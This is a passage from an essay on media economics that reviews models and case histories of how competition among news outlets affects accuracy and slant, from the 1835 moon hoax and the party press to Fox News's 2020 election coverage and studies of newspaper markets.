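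This argument depends on assumptions that may not hold. A monopolist might keep the $7 million as profit instead of hiring 70 reporters. A new paper might also attract people who did not buy one before, so total revenue would grow and the existing paper would lose less. This is more likely in a town whose residents want different kinds of news. If the new paper offers similar news to the same readers, it mostly takes revenue from the old one. The economist Julia Cagé tested the argument on French local newspapers in *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation*.

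An outlet with too few reporters may still publish accurate reports. It can print press releases correctly but miss the scandal behind them. Its readers will have fewer false beliefs than readers of a dishonest paper, but they will not learn things a larger newsroom would have uncovered.

### Dividing readers' attention

Outlets compete for readers' time as well as their money, and people spend very little time on politics. Aridor and colleagues recorded what appeared on people's smartphones during the 2024 American election. The median participant saw election-related terms for 21 seconds a day, according to Capozza and colleagues' review.

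Chen and Suen (2023), in *Competition for Attention and News Quality*, try to explain why the number of news outlets has grown while the quality of their work has declined. In their model, new outlets make the news industry as a whole more informative, so readers pay less attention to the existing outlets. Those outlets then have less to gain from good work and let quality slip. This gives readers even less reason to pay attention to them, and quality falls further. As in the model with divided readers, the industry as a whole can become more informative while a reader who stays with one outlet gets worse reports.

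Capozza and colleagues describe another model, proposed by Robert Akerlof and three co-authors in 2026. In this model, firms invest in grabbing attention, and some of what they sell is worthwhile only if people spend a long time on it. For example, a reader might have 30 minutes a day for news and want to read an investigative article that takes 20. Each outlet sends alerts that use up two minutes. With five outlets, the reader has just enough time left for the article. A sixth leaves 18 minutes, and the reader gives up partway through. No outlet has an incentive to send fewer alerts, because the time it saved would go to the others. In the model, shallow content can crowd out deep content, and people can become worse off as entering the market gets cheaper.

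The way online outlets earn money may make this worse. Capozza and colleagues observe that a printed newspaper sold all its stories together at one price, so the sports pages could help pay for investigations. A website can earn advertising revenue article by article, which weakens this subsidy. They also report that major German newspapers are considerably more likely to use emotional headlines online than in print. Competition for clicks between individual headlines could explain this, though a paper's online readers may also have different tastes from its print readers.

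Competition for attention can also reduce variety. Galperti and Trevino (2020), in *Coordination Motives and Competition for Attention in Information Markets*, model people who want to know about events and what others know about them, perhaps to coordinate with those others. In their model, news sources competing for attention all become equally accurate and equally clear, even though people would prefer a range. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, outlets adopt different slants because they compete on price for readers who like different slants. Whether competition produces more variety therefore depends on what outlets compete for.

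Readers' ability to recognise good work also matters. Chujvo (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, models providers who choose how much effort to make and consumers who either search for good content or take what comes. Careful work is worth the effort only if enough consumers look for it, and looking is worth the effort only if it leads them to something better. Quality collapses in some versions of the model and survives in others, depending on how well audiences can tell good content from bad. This is difficult for news audiences because accuracy is so hard to judge.

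### The race to publish first

If an outlet stops to check a breaking story, a rival may publish it first. On 18 April 2013 the *New York Post* filled its front page with a photograph of two men under the headline "Bag Men" and hinted that they had carried out the Boston Marathon bombing. Both were innocent, and one was 16 years old.

In *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, Shahanaghi (2022) models outlets that have heard a story and are waiting for confirmation, which eventually arrives only if the story is true. An outlet can publish at any time, and readers cannot see whether it has confirmation. It earns more if it publishes before its rivals and if readers believe it, but incurs a penalty if the story is false.

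Suppose the first outlet to publish a story earns 10 if readers fully believe it, later outlets earn nothing, and a false report costs 12. The editors think the story is as likely to be true as false. An outlet without rivals can expect to make 4 by publishing at once (10 minus half of 12) and 5 by waiting for confirmation (half of 10), so it waits. If two equally able outlets both wait, each has only a one-in-two chance of being first when the story is true, so waiting is worth 2.5. Publishing at once is still worth 4, so the outlets may not both wait.

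In this example, a penalty of 10 is enough to make a lone outlet wait. The penalty has to be 15 with two outlets and 18 with five. A penalty of 20 is enough for any number of outlets, so a severe enough penalty can offset any amount of competition. The temptation to publish without waiting is greatest when a story is probably true. If editors are 90 per cent sure of a story, a penalty of 10 is still enough for a lone outlet, but with two outlets it has to be 55.

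In Shahanaghi's model, errors can occur even without competition. If the penalty for a false report is only 6, a monopolist will sometimes publish without confirmation, because readers can't tell at the time whether a report has been confirmed. In equilibrium, readers expect this and think a published report is only 60 per cent likely to have been confirmed. The monopolist would be better off if it could commit to waiting for confirmation, because readers would then believe it completely.

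Competition also spreads errors from one outlet to another. Once one outlet publishes a story, the others become more confident that it is true, and some may publish immediately without confirming it themselves. Shahanaghi calls this a copycat effect and suggests that it explains why errors cluster, as they did in coverage of the Boston bombing and the 2000 presidential election. These unconfirmed follow-ups add no more evidence than reprints of a wire story.

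If an additional outlet adds its own reporters to the search, the longer it publishes nothing, the more the other outlets doubt the story. In Shahanaghi's simulations, moving from five outlets to six makes early reports less credible and later ones more credible. Dividing the same total investigative ability among more outlets, by contrast, leads them to publish more unconfirmed reports than a monopolist would.

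In *The newsroom dilemma*, Pant and Trombetta (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about competition. In their model, only good outlets can pay to research a story and learn the truth. Readers see which outlet published first, but not how long either spent on the work. If the second outlet to publish is right, readers infer that it did the research and must be a good outlet. A monopolist has no faster rival to be compared with, so being careful improves its reputation less.

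A rival can make an outlet more careful when being first is worth little, but when a scoop is worth a lot, the fear of losing it outweighs the reputation gained by being careful, and outlets rush. Pant and Trombetta expect accuracy to suffer most in reports of terrorist attacks and economic shocks, and to hold up better in slower investigations, such as those into sexual abuse by Hollywood executives. They cite Knobel's finding that investigative and fact-checking work made up a growing share of reporting at nine American newspapers between 1991 and 2011. That is consistent with their model, but nine papers are a small sample, and the share could have grown without any increase in investigations if the papers were shrinking.

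Their result also depends on what readers can see. If readers cannot tell which outlet published first, as may happen when two versions of a story appear side by side in a news feed, an outlet gets no credit for taking longer than its rival to check the story. If readers can see exactly how much time each outlet spent, a monopolist can prove its care just as well as an outlet with competitors. In both cases, competition only adds pressure to hurry.

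## Case histories: party papers, the yellow press and Fox News in 2020

The models' conclusions differ because their assumptions differ about what readers reward and whether readers learn that a report was wrong. In historical cases, letters, court records and the pages of rival papers can show what editors believed about both. This section covers four American cases: a hoax about life on the moon in 1835, the decline of party newspapers after 1870, New York's circulation war of the 1890s, and Fox News's coverage of the 2020 presidential election.

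Single cases can't show how competition affects accuracy in general. Most of these cases are famous because somebody exposed a falsehood, so they leave out falsehoods that nobody caught. We also can't see what the same outlets would have reported with fewer rivals. A private message may reveal an editor's motive, but the editor might have done the same thing without it.

### The moon hoax of 1835

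In the last week of August 1835, the New York *Sun* reported that the British astronomer Sir John Herschel had discovered life on the moon through an enormous telescope at the Cape of Good Hope. The six-part story, about 17,000 words long, began with the telescope and went on to describe lunar bison, beavers that walked on two legs and used fire, and men with wings. The *Sun* claimed to have copied the story from a Scottish scientific journal, and Herschel knew nothing about it.

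The *Sun* cost a penny and depended on high circulation and advertising, while most of its competitors cost six cents and relied on subscriptions or party money. The *Sun*'s owner, Benjamin Day, had hired the reporter Richard Adams Locke away from a six-cent paper that summer, and Locke soon proposed the scheme, according to American Heritage. The Wilson Quarterly's *Paper Moon* describes the articles as a satire on rival editors and a by-product of the competition for readers and advertisers.

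Several rivals recognised at once that the story was false. The *Commercial Advertiser* pointed out that nobody could have built such a telescope without the British press mentioning it. The *Journal of Commerce* had no doubt that someone in America had made the story up. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Great Moon Hoax* compares the responses of New York's papers and counts seven as sceptical, four as believers and three as unclear. Almost all of them still reprinted the text because their readers wanted it.

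The *Sun* then published a list of endorsements from other papers. It quoted the *Commercial Advertiser* as finding signs that the story came from across the Atlantic, but left out the previous sentence, which said that any man of common sense would see the deception. Someone who read only the *Sun* would have concluded that most of the press believed the story. Editors elsewhere did better when they could compare papers. On 29 August, the *New Haven Daily Herald* printed a summary without comment, based on a New York paper that believed the story. Two days later, after more New York papers had arrived, it reported that some of those papers considered the story a hoax.

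The most determined critic was James Gordon Bennett, whose *New York Herald* was the *Sun*'s main rival among the penny papers. A fire destroyed his press in mid-August, but when he resumed printing on 31 August, he published a column titled "The Astronomical Hoax Explained". A few days later he accused the *Sun* of telling "untruths for money". He gave up when he saw that the public did not share his anger.

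Museum of Hoaxes concludes that the *Sun* was already selling 19,000 or 20,000 copies on a normal day before the hoax, though histories often say the hoax more than doubled its circulation, from 8,000 to 19,360 copies a day. The figure of 19,360 comes from a boast the paper made on the fourth day of the series. Two weeks earlier, it had claimed sales of 26,000, when the *Herald* was out of action and readers were eager for news of riots in Baltimore. Few people needed to buy the *Sun* to read the story, since its rivals had printed it too.

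The *Sun* made its money from a pamphlet of the complete text. A writer said in 1859 that the paper had sold 60,000 copies of it in less than a month, at a shilling each. A New York shilling was worth 12.5 cents, so the sales would have come to $7,500. A day's sales of the newspaper, at a penny a copy, brought in less than $200.

Competing papers exposed the falsehood within days, as Milton or Mill would have hoped, but the exposure did not hurt the *Sun*. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume in their reputation model that readers think less of an outlet when they discover that it was wrong. But the historian Mario Castagnaro argues that readers in the 1830s did not yet expect newspapers to keep fact and fiction apart, and that credibility was not their main reason for buying one. It is also unclear how many readers the *Sun* deceived. Later memoirs describe nearly universal belief, but their writers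 had reason to exaggerate, and no one surveyed readers at the time.

### From party organs to independent papers

Many American newspapers in the 19th century did not claim to be impartial. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) used trade directories that listed each paper's politics to study daily papers in 152 large cities. In 1870, 11 per cent of the papers called themselves independent. By 1920, 62 per cent did, and their share of circulation had grown from 26 to 73 per cent. These figures include papers listed as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". Without them, independents made up 40 per cent of papers and 44 per cent of circulation in 1920.

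"Independent" in these directories meant only that a paper declared no party. To see whether the reporting had also changed, Gentzkow and colleagues searched scanned newspapers for words that usually accompany argument instead of fact. They divided the count for each word by the count for "January" to allow for changes in the amount of text. In the 1850s "slander" appeared about a twelfth as often as "January", and by the 1920s only a thirtieth as often. The relative use of "honest" fell by about half. This is evidence of a calmer style, mostly in small-town papers, but not of more accurate reporting.

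They therefore compared how papers covered two scandals fifty years apart. The first, in 1872, involved Crédit Mobilier, a company that built the Union Pacific Railroad, which received large federal grants and loans. (Gentzkow and Shapiro's later essay misdates the scandal to 1879.) Oakes Ames, a congressman with a stake in the company, sold its shares to other politicians for about what the shares paid in one year's dividends.

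On 4 September 1872, two months before a presidential election, the *Sun* published a letter in which Ames listed the buyers. They included the vice-president and the speaker of the House of Representatives, and all but one were Republican supporters of President Ulysses Grant. The *Sun* got the letter from Henry McComb, who had fallen out with Ames over railroad stock. The paper, which had once made up a story about men on the moon, ran this true one under headlines such as "The King of Frauds".

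Gentzkow and colleagues coded 224 articles from seventeen newspapers in the weeks after the letter appeared:

| September 1872 | Republican papers that supported Grant | Democratic and anti-Grant papers | Independent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Share of nine key facts reported | 54% | 69% | 67% |
| Space given to the story (pro-Grant papers = 1) | 1 | 3.9 | 9.0 |
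| Uses of "lie" and its synonyms per article, in the first two paragraphs | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The table understates the difference in what readers learned, because eight of the nine "facts" were denials by the accused politicians and the ninth was the letter itself. Four of the eight pro-Grant papers only alluded to the letter that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* introduced the story with the subheadline "The Whole Thing Proven to be False".

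A reader in a large city could have put the facts together by reading papers from both parties, and Gentzkow and Shapiro note that many people at the time read more than one paper. But in a quarter of the large cities that had a daily in 1870, every daily supported the same party. People there had to depend on papers from elsewhere for the other party's coverage.

By February 1873, when congressional committees reported on the affair, the pro-Grant papers were printing the key facts as often as other papers, though they still gave the story less space. Pressure from their rivals, which had been covering the scandal for five months, may be one reason. But the committees had also taken testimony that was hard to dismiss as a campaign lie, and Grant had won re-election in November, so the papers had less to gain from denial. We can't tell from this case which of these mattered most.

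The second scandal was Teapot Dome, named after a naval oil reserve in Wyoming. In April 1922 a financial newspaper reported that the government had leased the reserve to an oil company. The interior secretary, Albert Fall, had approved the lease, and a court later convicted him of taking a bribe. This time Gentzkow and colleagues found almost no use of "lie" or the editorial "we" in the seventeen papers they studied. But some papers still left out news of the scandal. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the oil leases for more than two weeks, and three others reported just one of eight key facts. By then many more city residents could get the story from an independent paper.

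#### Why the party press declined

In Gentzkow and colleagues' explanation of the change, an owner with a story that would embarrass the party weighs the profit from printing it against the favours the party would withdraw. Suppose each extra copy sold earns a cent after printing costs, and the party's goodwill is worth $500. The owner will suppress a story that would sell 10,000 extra copies and earn $100, but print one that would sell 60,000 and earn $600. A rival can increase these extra sales, because the paper with the better story may win readers from the other.

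The commercial stakes did grow. The price of newsprint, adjusted for inflation, fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910. Combined circulation in the cities studied rose from 1.37 million copies a day in 1870 to 20.5 million in 1920. Advertising provided half of newspapers' income in 1880 and 64 per cent in 1910. The share of cities with at least three dailies rose from 31 per cent in 1870 to 65 per cent in 1890, then fell to 55 per cent in 1920.

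Independents gained most in the cities that grew fastest, as the explanation predicts. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the increase in the independents' share of circulation. In 1872, papers with higher circulation also reported more of the facts about Crédit Mobilier, though the *New York Herald* was remarkably uninformative despite its enormous circulation. Because costs, advertising, city size and the number of rivals all changed together, the study does not separate their effects.

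The timing raises doubts about how much was due to competition. Until 1910, most of the additional independents were new papers. In the 1910s, independents' share of all dailies rose from 45 to 62 per cent, mainly because party papers dropped their affiliations. But the number of dailies in these cities fell over the same decade, from 467 to 421, and the share of newspaper cities in which every daily was independent rose from 11 to 32 per cent. A paper whose rivals have closed has good reason to appeal to both parties, like the monopolist in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model that took a middle position. However, circulation was spread a little more evenly among the surviving papers, so by that measure competition had increased.

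It is also unclear how much political favours sustained the party press. In *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues studied how Republican and Democratic dailies fared between 1869 and 1928 when control of a state government changed hands, including after very close elections. They found no evidence that the party in power changed the partisan mix of the press. If governments were buying support on a large scale, we might expect the winning party's papers to have grown relative to their rivals. Party papers may have survived partly because readers liked them, in which case some of their slant was a response to demand.

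### The yellow press and the *New York Times*

Commercial competition could also reward exaggeration, as it did in New York. In 1895 William Randolph Hearst bought the struggling *New York Journal* and sold it for a cent, half the price of Joseph Pulitzer's *World*. He also hired away much of the *World*'s Sunday staff. By early 1896 the *Journal* was selling around 150,000 copies a day, and Pulitzer cut the *World*'s price to a cent.

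Both papers ran huge headlines, lavish illustrations, crime stories and campaigns against corrupt officials. In early 1897 Ervin Wardman, who edited the rival *New York Press*, began attacking their style as "yellow journalism". Libraries and clubs removed the two papers from their reading rooms, but the public kept buying them.

On 15 February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 men. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt. Two days later, the *Journal* announced on its front page that an enemy was responsible for the explosion and offered a $50,000 reward for proof of who did it. The *World* asked whether a bomb or a torpedo had caused it. Neither paper had good evidence. The *Journal* soon claimed daily sales of more than a million copies.

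E. L. Godkin, the editor of the *Evening Post*, called the two papers' behaviour the most disgraceful in the history of American journalism. He could condemn their haste but not prove them wrong, because no one knew what had caused the explosion. In March a naval court of inquiry blamed a mine, without saying who had laid it. In 1976 a team led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps with a fire in a coal bunker. That was too late to affect anyone's reputation, and experts still disagree about the cause.

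The two papers did catch each other copying. In June 1898 the *Journal* reported the death in Cuba of an Austrian artillery officer, Colonel Reflipe W. Thenuz. The *World* ran the story too and added invented details. The *Journal* then revealed that it had made up the colonel and that his name was a rearrangement of "We pilfer the news". Readers who had seen the report in both papers therefore had only one source for it.

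Many popular accounts go further and claim that Hearst and Pulitzer started the Spanish-American War, which began in April 1898. The historian W. Joseph Campbell disputes this in *Yellow Journalism: Puncturing the Myths, Defining the Legacies* (2001). He searched the papers of President William McKinley's officials and found almost no sign that the yellow press had influenced their decisions. He attributes the war to a diplomatic deadlock in which the Cuban rebels would accept nothing less than independence, Spain would not grant it, and the Americans would no longer tolerate a war that had caused mass starvation. Most newspapers outside New York did not follow the *Journal*'s example.

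Campbell also doubts the best-known piece of evidence against Hearst. In early 1897 the artist Frederic Remington supposedly cabled from Cuba that there would be no war, and Hearst supposedly replied, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war." The only source is a 1901 memoir by the journalist James Creelman, who was in Europe at the time. Neither telegram has been found, and Hearst denied sending his. Spanish censors would probably have stopped such a message. The exchange also makes little sense, since Remington had gone to Cuba to draw a war that had been under way for two years.

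Campbell's argument concerns the effect of the coverage, not its accuracy. The *Journal* printed a guess as fact and sold more papers while doing so, whether or not anyone in Washington paid attention.

Adolph Ochs succeeded in the same city with a very different paper, the *New York Times*. When he bought it in August 1896, it was losing money and selling about 9,000 copies a day. He promised impartial news, adopted the slogan "All the News That's Fit to Print", and advertised the *Times* as a paper that would not soil the breakfast cloth. By 1898 it was selling about 25,000 copies. That October Ochs cut the price from three cents to one, and within a year circulation had tripled to around 75,000.

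Ochs's success shows that some New Yorkers would buy a sober paper, but most of the growth came after he cut the price, so it doesn't show how many would have paid more. Even then, the *Times* sold far fewer copies than the *Journal* or the *World*. Many of its readers worked in business or the professions and had practical reasons to want reliable news. Competition in New York rewarded both restraint and exaggeration because the city had enough readers to support papers of each kind.

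### Fox News after the 2020 election

On election night in November 2020, Fox News became the first major American network to project, correctly, that Joe Biden would win Arizona. But many of Fox's viewers supported Donald Trump, who attacked the network and urged them to watch smaller right-wing channels such as Newsmax and OANN instead. Viewers left in large numbers, according to Michigan Public's *Fox News faces critical test in 2nd case over false 2020 election* (2025), an NPR report. In one hour on 7 December, a Newsmax programme drew more viewers aged 25 to 54 than Fox did.

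Over the following weeks, Fox's hosts and guests repeatedly aired false claims that two voting-technology companies, Dominion and Smartmatic, had helped steal the election. Smartmatic's technology was used in only one American jurisdiction that year, Los Angeles County, which Biden was almost certain to win anyway.

Both companies sued for defamation, and the lawsuits gave their lawyers access to Fox's internal messages. According to Mediaite's *Court Grants Fox News Additional Discovery in Smartmatic Case*, executives and presenters called the claims "bonkers" and "comic book stuff", and worried about losing viewers to Newsmax and OANN. In December 2020 the host Jesse Watters texted a colleague about "how incredible our ratings would be" if Fox fully backed Trump's "Stop the Steal" campaign. Watters later testified that he had never found the claims about voting machines credible.

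The messages also show how a Fox host and the network's chief executive reacted when colleagues corrected the record. According to Dominion's court filing of February 2023, after the Fox reporter Jacqui Heinrich fact-checked a Trump tweet about Dominion, the host Tucker Carlson told two fellow hosts that she should be fired, saying she was hurting the company and its share price was down. When another Fox journalist fact-checked election claims on air in December 2020, the chief executive, Suzanne Scott, complained that this was bad for business.

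Most other American news organisations were reporting that the claims had no basis, so viewers who wanted the truth could easily have found it. But Fox feared the channels that endorsed the claims more enthusiastically, because the viewers most likely to leave were moving to them. Competition for those viewers therefore rewarded the falsehood. They may have enjoyed hearing that Trump had won, or they may have taken the Arizona projection as a sign that Fox had become unreliable. The internal messages don't settle this, because they show only what Fox's staff thought the audience wanted.

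Fear of losing viewers to Newsmax was probably not the only cause of Fox's slant. In a workplace survey in the summer of 2020, months before viewers began to leave, one Fox employee wrote that the network's presenters seemed to be working for the Trump administration. Fox's lawyers called the survey comments a cherry-picked handful. Jeanine Pirro, a host who repeated the fraud claims, had texted the head of the Republican National Committee before the election that she worked hard "for the President and party". Some of the slant may therefore have come from the network itself rather than from viewer demand.

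Fox defended its coverage as legitimate reporting of newsworthy claims by a president and his lawyers. Straight Arrow News' *Smartmatic says Fox News destroyed evidence in $2.7 billion defamation case* reports that Fox has also argued in that case that its hosts believed the claims were plausible. The hosts' beliefs matter because the companies have to prove "actual malice", meaning that Fox knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. This requirement makes defamation cases over public controversies hard to win under American law.

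#### What the falsehoods cost

Legal threats had some effect on Fox when contradiction by other outlets had not. After Smartmatic threatened to sue, Fox broadcast an interview in which Eddie Perez, an outside expert on voting technology, rejected the allegations one by one. Perez told NPR that he did not consider the interview a correction, because it did not mention that Fox had aired the claims. Smartmatic filed its lawsuit in February 2021, naming Lou Dobbs among other Fox hosts, and Fox cancelled his show the next day.

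In 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that the statements about Dominion were false, which left a jury to decide whether Fox had acted with actual malice. Just before the trial was due to start in April, Fox paid $787.5 million to settle, about two-thirds of what its parent company had earned in the previous financial year. Fox acknowledged the court's rulings but admitted no error. Another judge later allowed New York City's pension funds and the state of Oregon, both shareholders, to sue the parent company's board (CNN, 2025).

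Newsmax also settled a defamation case, paying Smartmatic $40 million in 2024, according to Washington Examiner's *Fox News granted additional discovery in Smartmatic voting machine case* (2026). Guests on Newsmax programmes had said that Smartmatic's software switched millions of votes and that the company had ties to Venezuela's socialist leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Smartmatic, Newsmax Settle Defamation Case on Eve of Trial*. In April 2025 the judge from the Fox case found that Newsmax had defamed Dominion, as The Desk's *Delaware judge says Newsmax defamed Dominion Voting Systems* (2025) reported, though he left some questions for a jury. Newsmax agreed that August to pay Dominion $67 million, bringing the two settlements to well over half of its 2024 revenue.

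Smartmatic's $2.7 billion case against Fox has moved more slowly. In December 2025, both sides asked a New York judge to decide key points without a trial. By then, federal prosecutors had charged Smartmatic with bribing an official in the Philippines, which the company denies. In May 2026, an appeals court allowed Fox to gather evidence on whether those charges had damaged Smartmatic's business, but refused to pause the case while the criminal proceedings continued. The evidence could reduce any damages, but it is irrelevant to whether Fox's statements were true. The case was still pending in September 2026, according to Decoding Fox News's *A Timeline of Maria Bartiromo, Election Denialism and a $2.7 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), published the day after Fox dismissed Bartiromo, another host named in the suit.

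These payments are large enough to change how a news company weighs ratings against accuracy, but they are hard to predict. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that Patrick Byrne, a businessman who had financed a film about the 2020 election, was not liable to a former Dominion executive. The question of actual malice decided the case (Johnson, *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart*, 2026). A victim may also drop a suit. After a former Republican election official bought Dominion and renamed it, the company dropped its suit against Mike Lindell, a prominent promoter of the fraud claims, in June 2026 (ABC News, *Voting machine company drops $1B defamation suit against Mike Lindell*, 2026).

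Defamation law also protects only people and companies that a false statement clearly identifies. Fox paid for falsehoods about Dominion because Dominion could sue. If Fox's hosts had said only that thousands of dead people had voted, they would have misled viewers about the same election, but no company could have sued. Defamation liability for AI assistants would likewise not cover false answers that identify no person or company.

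## Newspaper and television markets: what happens when rivals enter, leave or merge

Fox's internal messages show what one network thought its viewers wanted, but not how often audiences, rather than owners, decide which way the news leans. Economists have tried to measure this across hundreds of markets because the effect of competition depends on it.

### Readers, owners and slant

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared the language of 433 American daily newspapers with the language of politicians. The newspapers accounted for 74 per cent of the country's daily circulation.

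Gentzkow and Shapiro started with speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans called the federal tax on dead people's assets the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked out 1,000 phrases of two or three words that clearly separated the parties, then counted how often each newspaper used them in its news coverage, leaving out opinion pieces where they could.

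To turn these counts into a score, they estimated how the use of each phrase varied with George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the speaker's constituency. Suppose "death tax" makes up 2 in every 1,000 of these phrases for members from constituencies where Bush got 40 per cent, and 6 in 1,000 where he got 60 per cent. A newspaper that uses it 4 times in 1,000 then resembles a member from a constituency where Bush got 50 per cent. The score combines all the phrases this way, giving more weight to those whose use differs more between the parties. The average paper scored 47 per cent.

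Local voters' politics explained 22 per cent of the variation in slant among papers in the same state. Ownership explained 4 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner had similar slants, but mostly because chains tend to own papers in similar places. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

Both percentages are low partly because the score is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, whose politics they already knew, only 37 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences. If newspapers are as hard to score as politicians, readers account for roughly three-fifths of the real variation (22/37) and owners for about a tenth.

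Newspapers might also have shaped their readers' politics instead of following them. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts how people vote but is unlikely to be changed by a newspaper. Papers in churchgoing areas leaned further right, as expected if papers follow their readers. Journalists' own politics do not seem to explain the pattern, because stories from papers' Washington bureaus, whose reporters live far from their readers, also leaned towards the readers' politics.

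Newspapers had a strong incentive to match their slant to their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a typical paper would lose about 18 per cent of its circulation if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, though the estimate is imprecise.

Their score compares papers with one another, not with the facts, so a paper could use both parties' phrases equally and still get its stories wrong. Phrase counts can also mislead. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to drop the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, because it scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from its use of the phrase "African American", which in Congress is a strong sign of a liberal speaker.

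A broad slant score can also hide an owner's influence on particular subjects. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research that found more favourable coverage of the 1996 Telecommunications Act in newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from it. Few of the newspapers in their own study had a competitor in the same city, so the study shows that local monopolists already lean towards their readers, but not whether a rival would make them lean more or less.

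### Fox, CNN and MSNBC

The evidence from cable news is different. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) relies on the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a low number. Fox News might be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another, depending largely on when the local cable company upgraded its equipment and finished negotiating with several new channels in the 1990s. The number was therefore close to random.

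Martin and Yurukoglu checked that cable companies had not simply given Fox lower channel numbers where people already liked it. Satellite customers, who all saw a national line-up, did not watch Fox more in towns where it had a low cable number than they did elsewhere. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican share of their presidential vote rose by 0.3 percentage points. The same extra time with MSNBC had no clear effect.

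They also measured the channels' slant by comparing their transcripts with speeches in Congress, and estimated which slant would have attracted the largest audience for each channel. For all three, that slant was fairly close to the centre. By 2008 Fox was well to the right of it, and moving to the centre would have added about 35 minutes a week to Fox's average viewing time of around an hour. Fox was much closer to the slant that would have won the most votes for Republicans.

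An owner who cared more about politics than ratings would choose such a position, but Martin and Yurukoglu do not conclude that Fox's owner did. Their calculation assumes that CNN and MSNBC would have kept their own political positions. Advertisers may also pay more for some viewers than others, and cable companies, whose fees made up 64 per cent of Fox's revenue in 2015, may pay more for a distinctive channel.

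Whatever the reason, competition from two channels closer to the centre did not pull Fox there. In some models, competition removes an owner's slant, but cable fees weaken that pressure. The estimates end in 2008, so they don't show which slant would have drawn the most viewers in 2020, when Fox feared channels to its right.

### Do rivals take opposite sides?

Because few American cities still have competing daily papers, economists have looked at a period when hundreds did. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, studied the daily press in 1924, when radio was still new and most papers were or had been affiliated with one of the two main parties.

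Readers preferred papers that shared their politics. In towns where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, Republican papers sold 10 per cent more relative to Democratic ones. New papers also tended to differ politically from existing ones. Among towns that voted alike, a new paper was 15 percentage points less likely to be Republican for each Republican paper already there.

A second newspaper can gain readers by taking the opposite political side from the first. In a town with 600 Republican readers and 400 Democratic ones, the first paper does best as a Republican paper. A second Republican paper could expect about 300 readers, but a Democratic one could have 400. Taking the other side also helps with advertisers, who will pay less for space in the second paper if its readers have already seen their advertisement in the first.

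Comparing towns can hide this effect. A town with two Republican papers may be more Republican than its votes suggest, which would make the papers seem to imitate each other. Gentzkow and colleagues accounted for this by looking at neighbouring markets, close enough to have similar readers but too far apart for their papers to compete. If papers in neighbouring markets also lean the same way, hidden similarities among readers are probably the reason.

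They then built a model in which newspapers decide whether to open, which party to support and what to charge, and used it to simulate several policies. They measured diversity by how many towns had newspapers supporting each party, how many households lived in those towns, and how many households read newspapers from both sides.

| Simulated policy | Economic welfare | Political diversity |
|---|---|---|
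| Papers agree on the price they charge readers | Falls | Mixed effects |
| Papers agree on advertising rates | Rises | Rises |
| Papers agree on both but keep separate newsrooms | No loss | Rises |
| One owner has the sole right to publish in a town | Falls | Falls |
| Government subsidises papers | Rises | Rises |

Letting competing newspapers fix advertising rates together can help readers. Higher rates make each reader worth more to a newspaper, so papers cut their cover prices to attract more of them. The extra advertising revenue also means more papers can afford to open. American law has allowed a similar arrangement, the joint operating agreement, in which two papers sell subscriptions and advertising together while their newsrooms compete.

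The simulations are only as reliable as the model behind them, which rests partly on assumptions. For example, Gentzkow and colleagues had no independent evidence of how readers respond to prices, so they inferred this by assuming that newspapers had set the most profitable prices. They also left out 142 newspapers that had always called themselves independent. More fundamentally, a newspaper's party label is weak evidence of its accuracy. A Democratic newspaper makes a Republican town better informed only if it prints true things that the Republican newspaper leaves out.

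### Scandals with and without a rival

Scandals are a good test of partisan bias, because each party has a reason to ignore its own. Fonseca Galvis, Snyder and Song (2016), in *Newspaper Market Structure and Behavior*, used keyword searches to measure how much attention 159 American newspapers gave to 121 political scandals between 1870 and 1910. Party papers covered the other side's scandals much more heavily than their own side's. On average, papers with two competitors showed about half as much of this bias as papers with none.

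Suppose a Republican monopoly paper ran ten articles on a Democratic scandal and four on a similar Republican one, a gap of six. By this estimate, the gap would be about three if the paper had two competitors. Petrova (2012), in *Discussion of Fonseca, Snyder, and Song*, pointed out that monopoly papers substantially under-reported scandals about members of their own parties.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that competition makes newspapers publish unwelcome facts. But a keyword search counts articles that dismiss a scandal as a lie as well as those that expose it, and many Republican articles during the Crédit Mobilier affair dismissed the scandal. Cities with three newspapers also tended to be larger, which may explain some of the difference.

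The result goes against Mullainathan and Shleifer's prediction that two rivals will each slant more than a monopolist would. The 1924 newspapers did take opposite sides, as the model predicts. But a paper can choose a party to attract readers and still feel obliged to report a scandal that a local rival has on its front page. Scandals also tend to produce hearings and trials, which show readers who was right. On subjects where readers get less of this evidence, a rival may restrain a party paper less.

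### French newsrooms after a rival arrives

A second newspaper may make the first more even-handed but also leave it with fewer reporters. Cagé (2017), in *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, measured the effect on staffing in France, using records of 287 local daily newspapers from 1944 to 2014. She compared départements (roughly, counties) that gained a new paper with similar ones that did not gain one that year. Circulation and staffing had followed similar trends in both groups before the new paper arrived.

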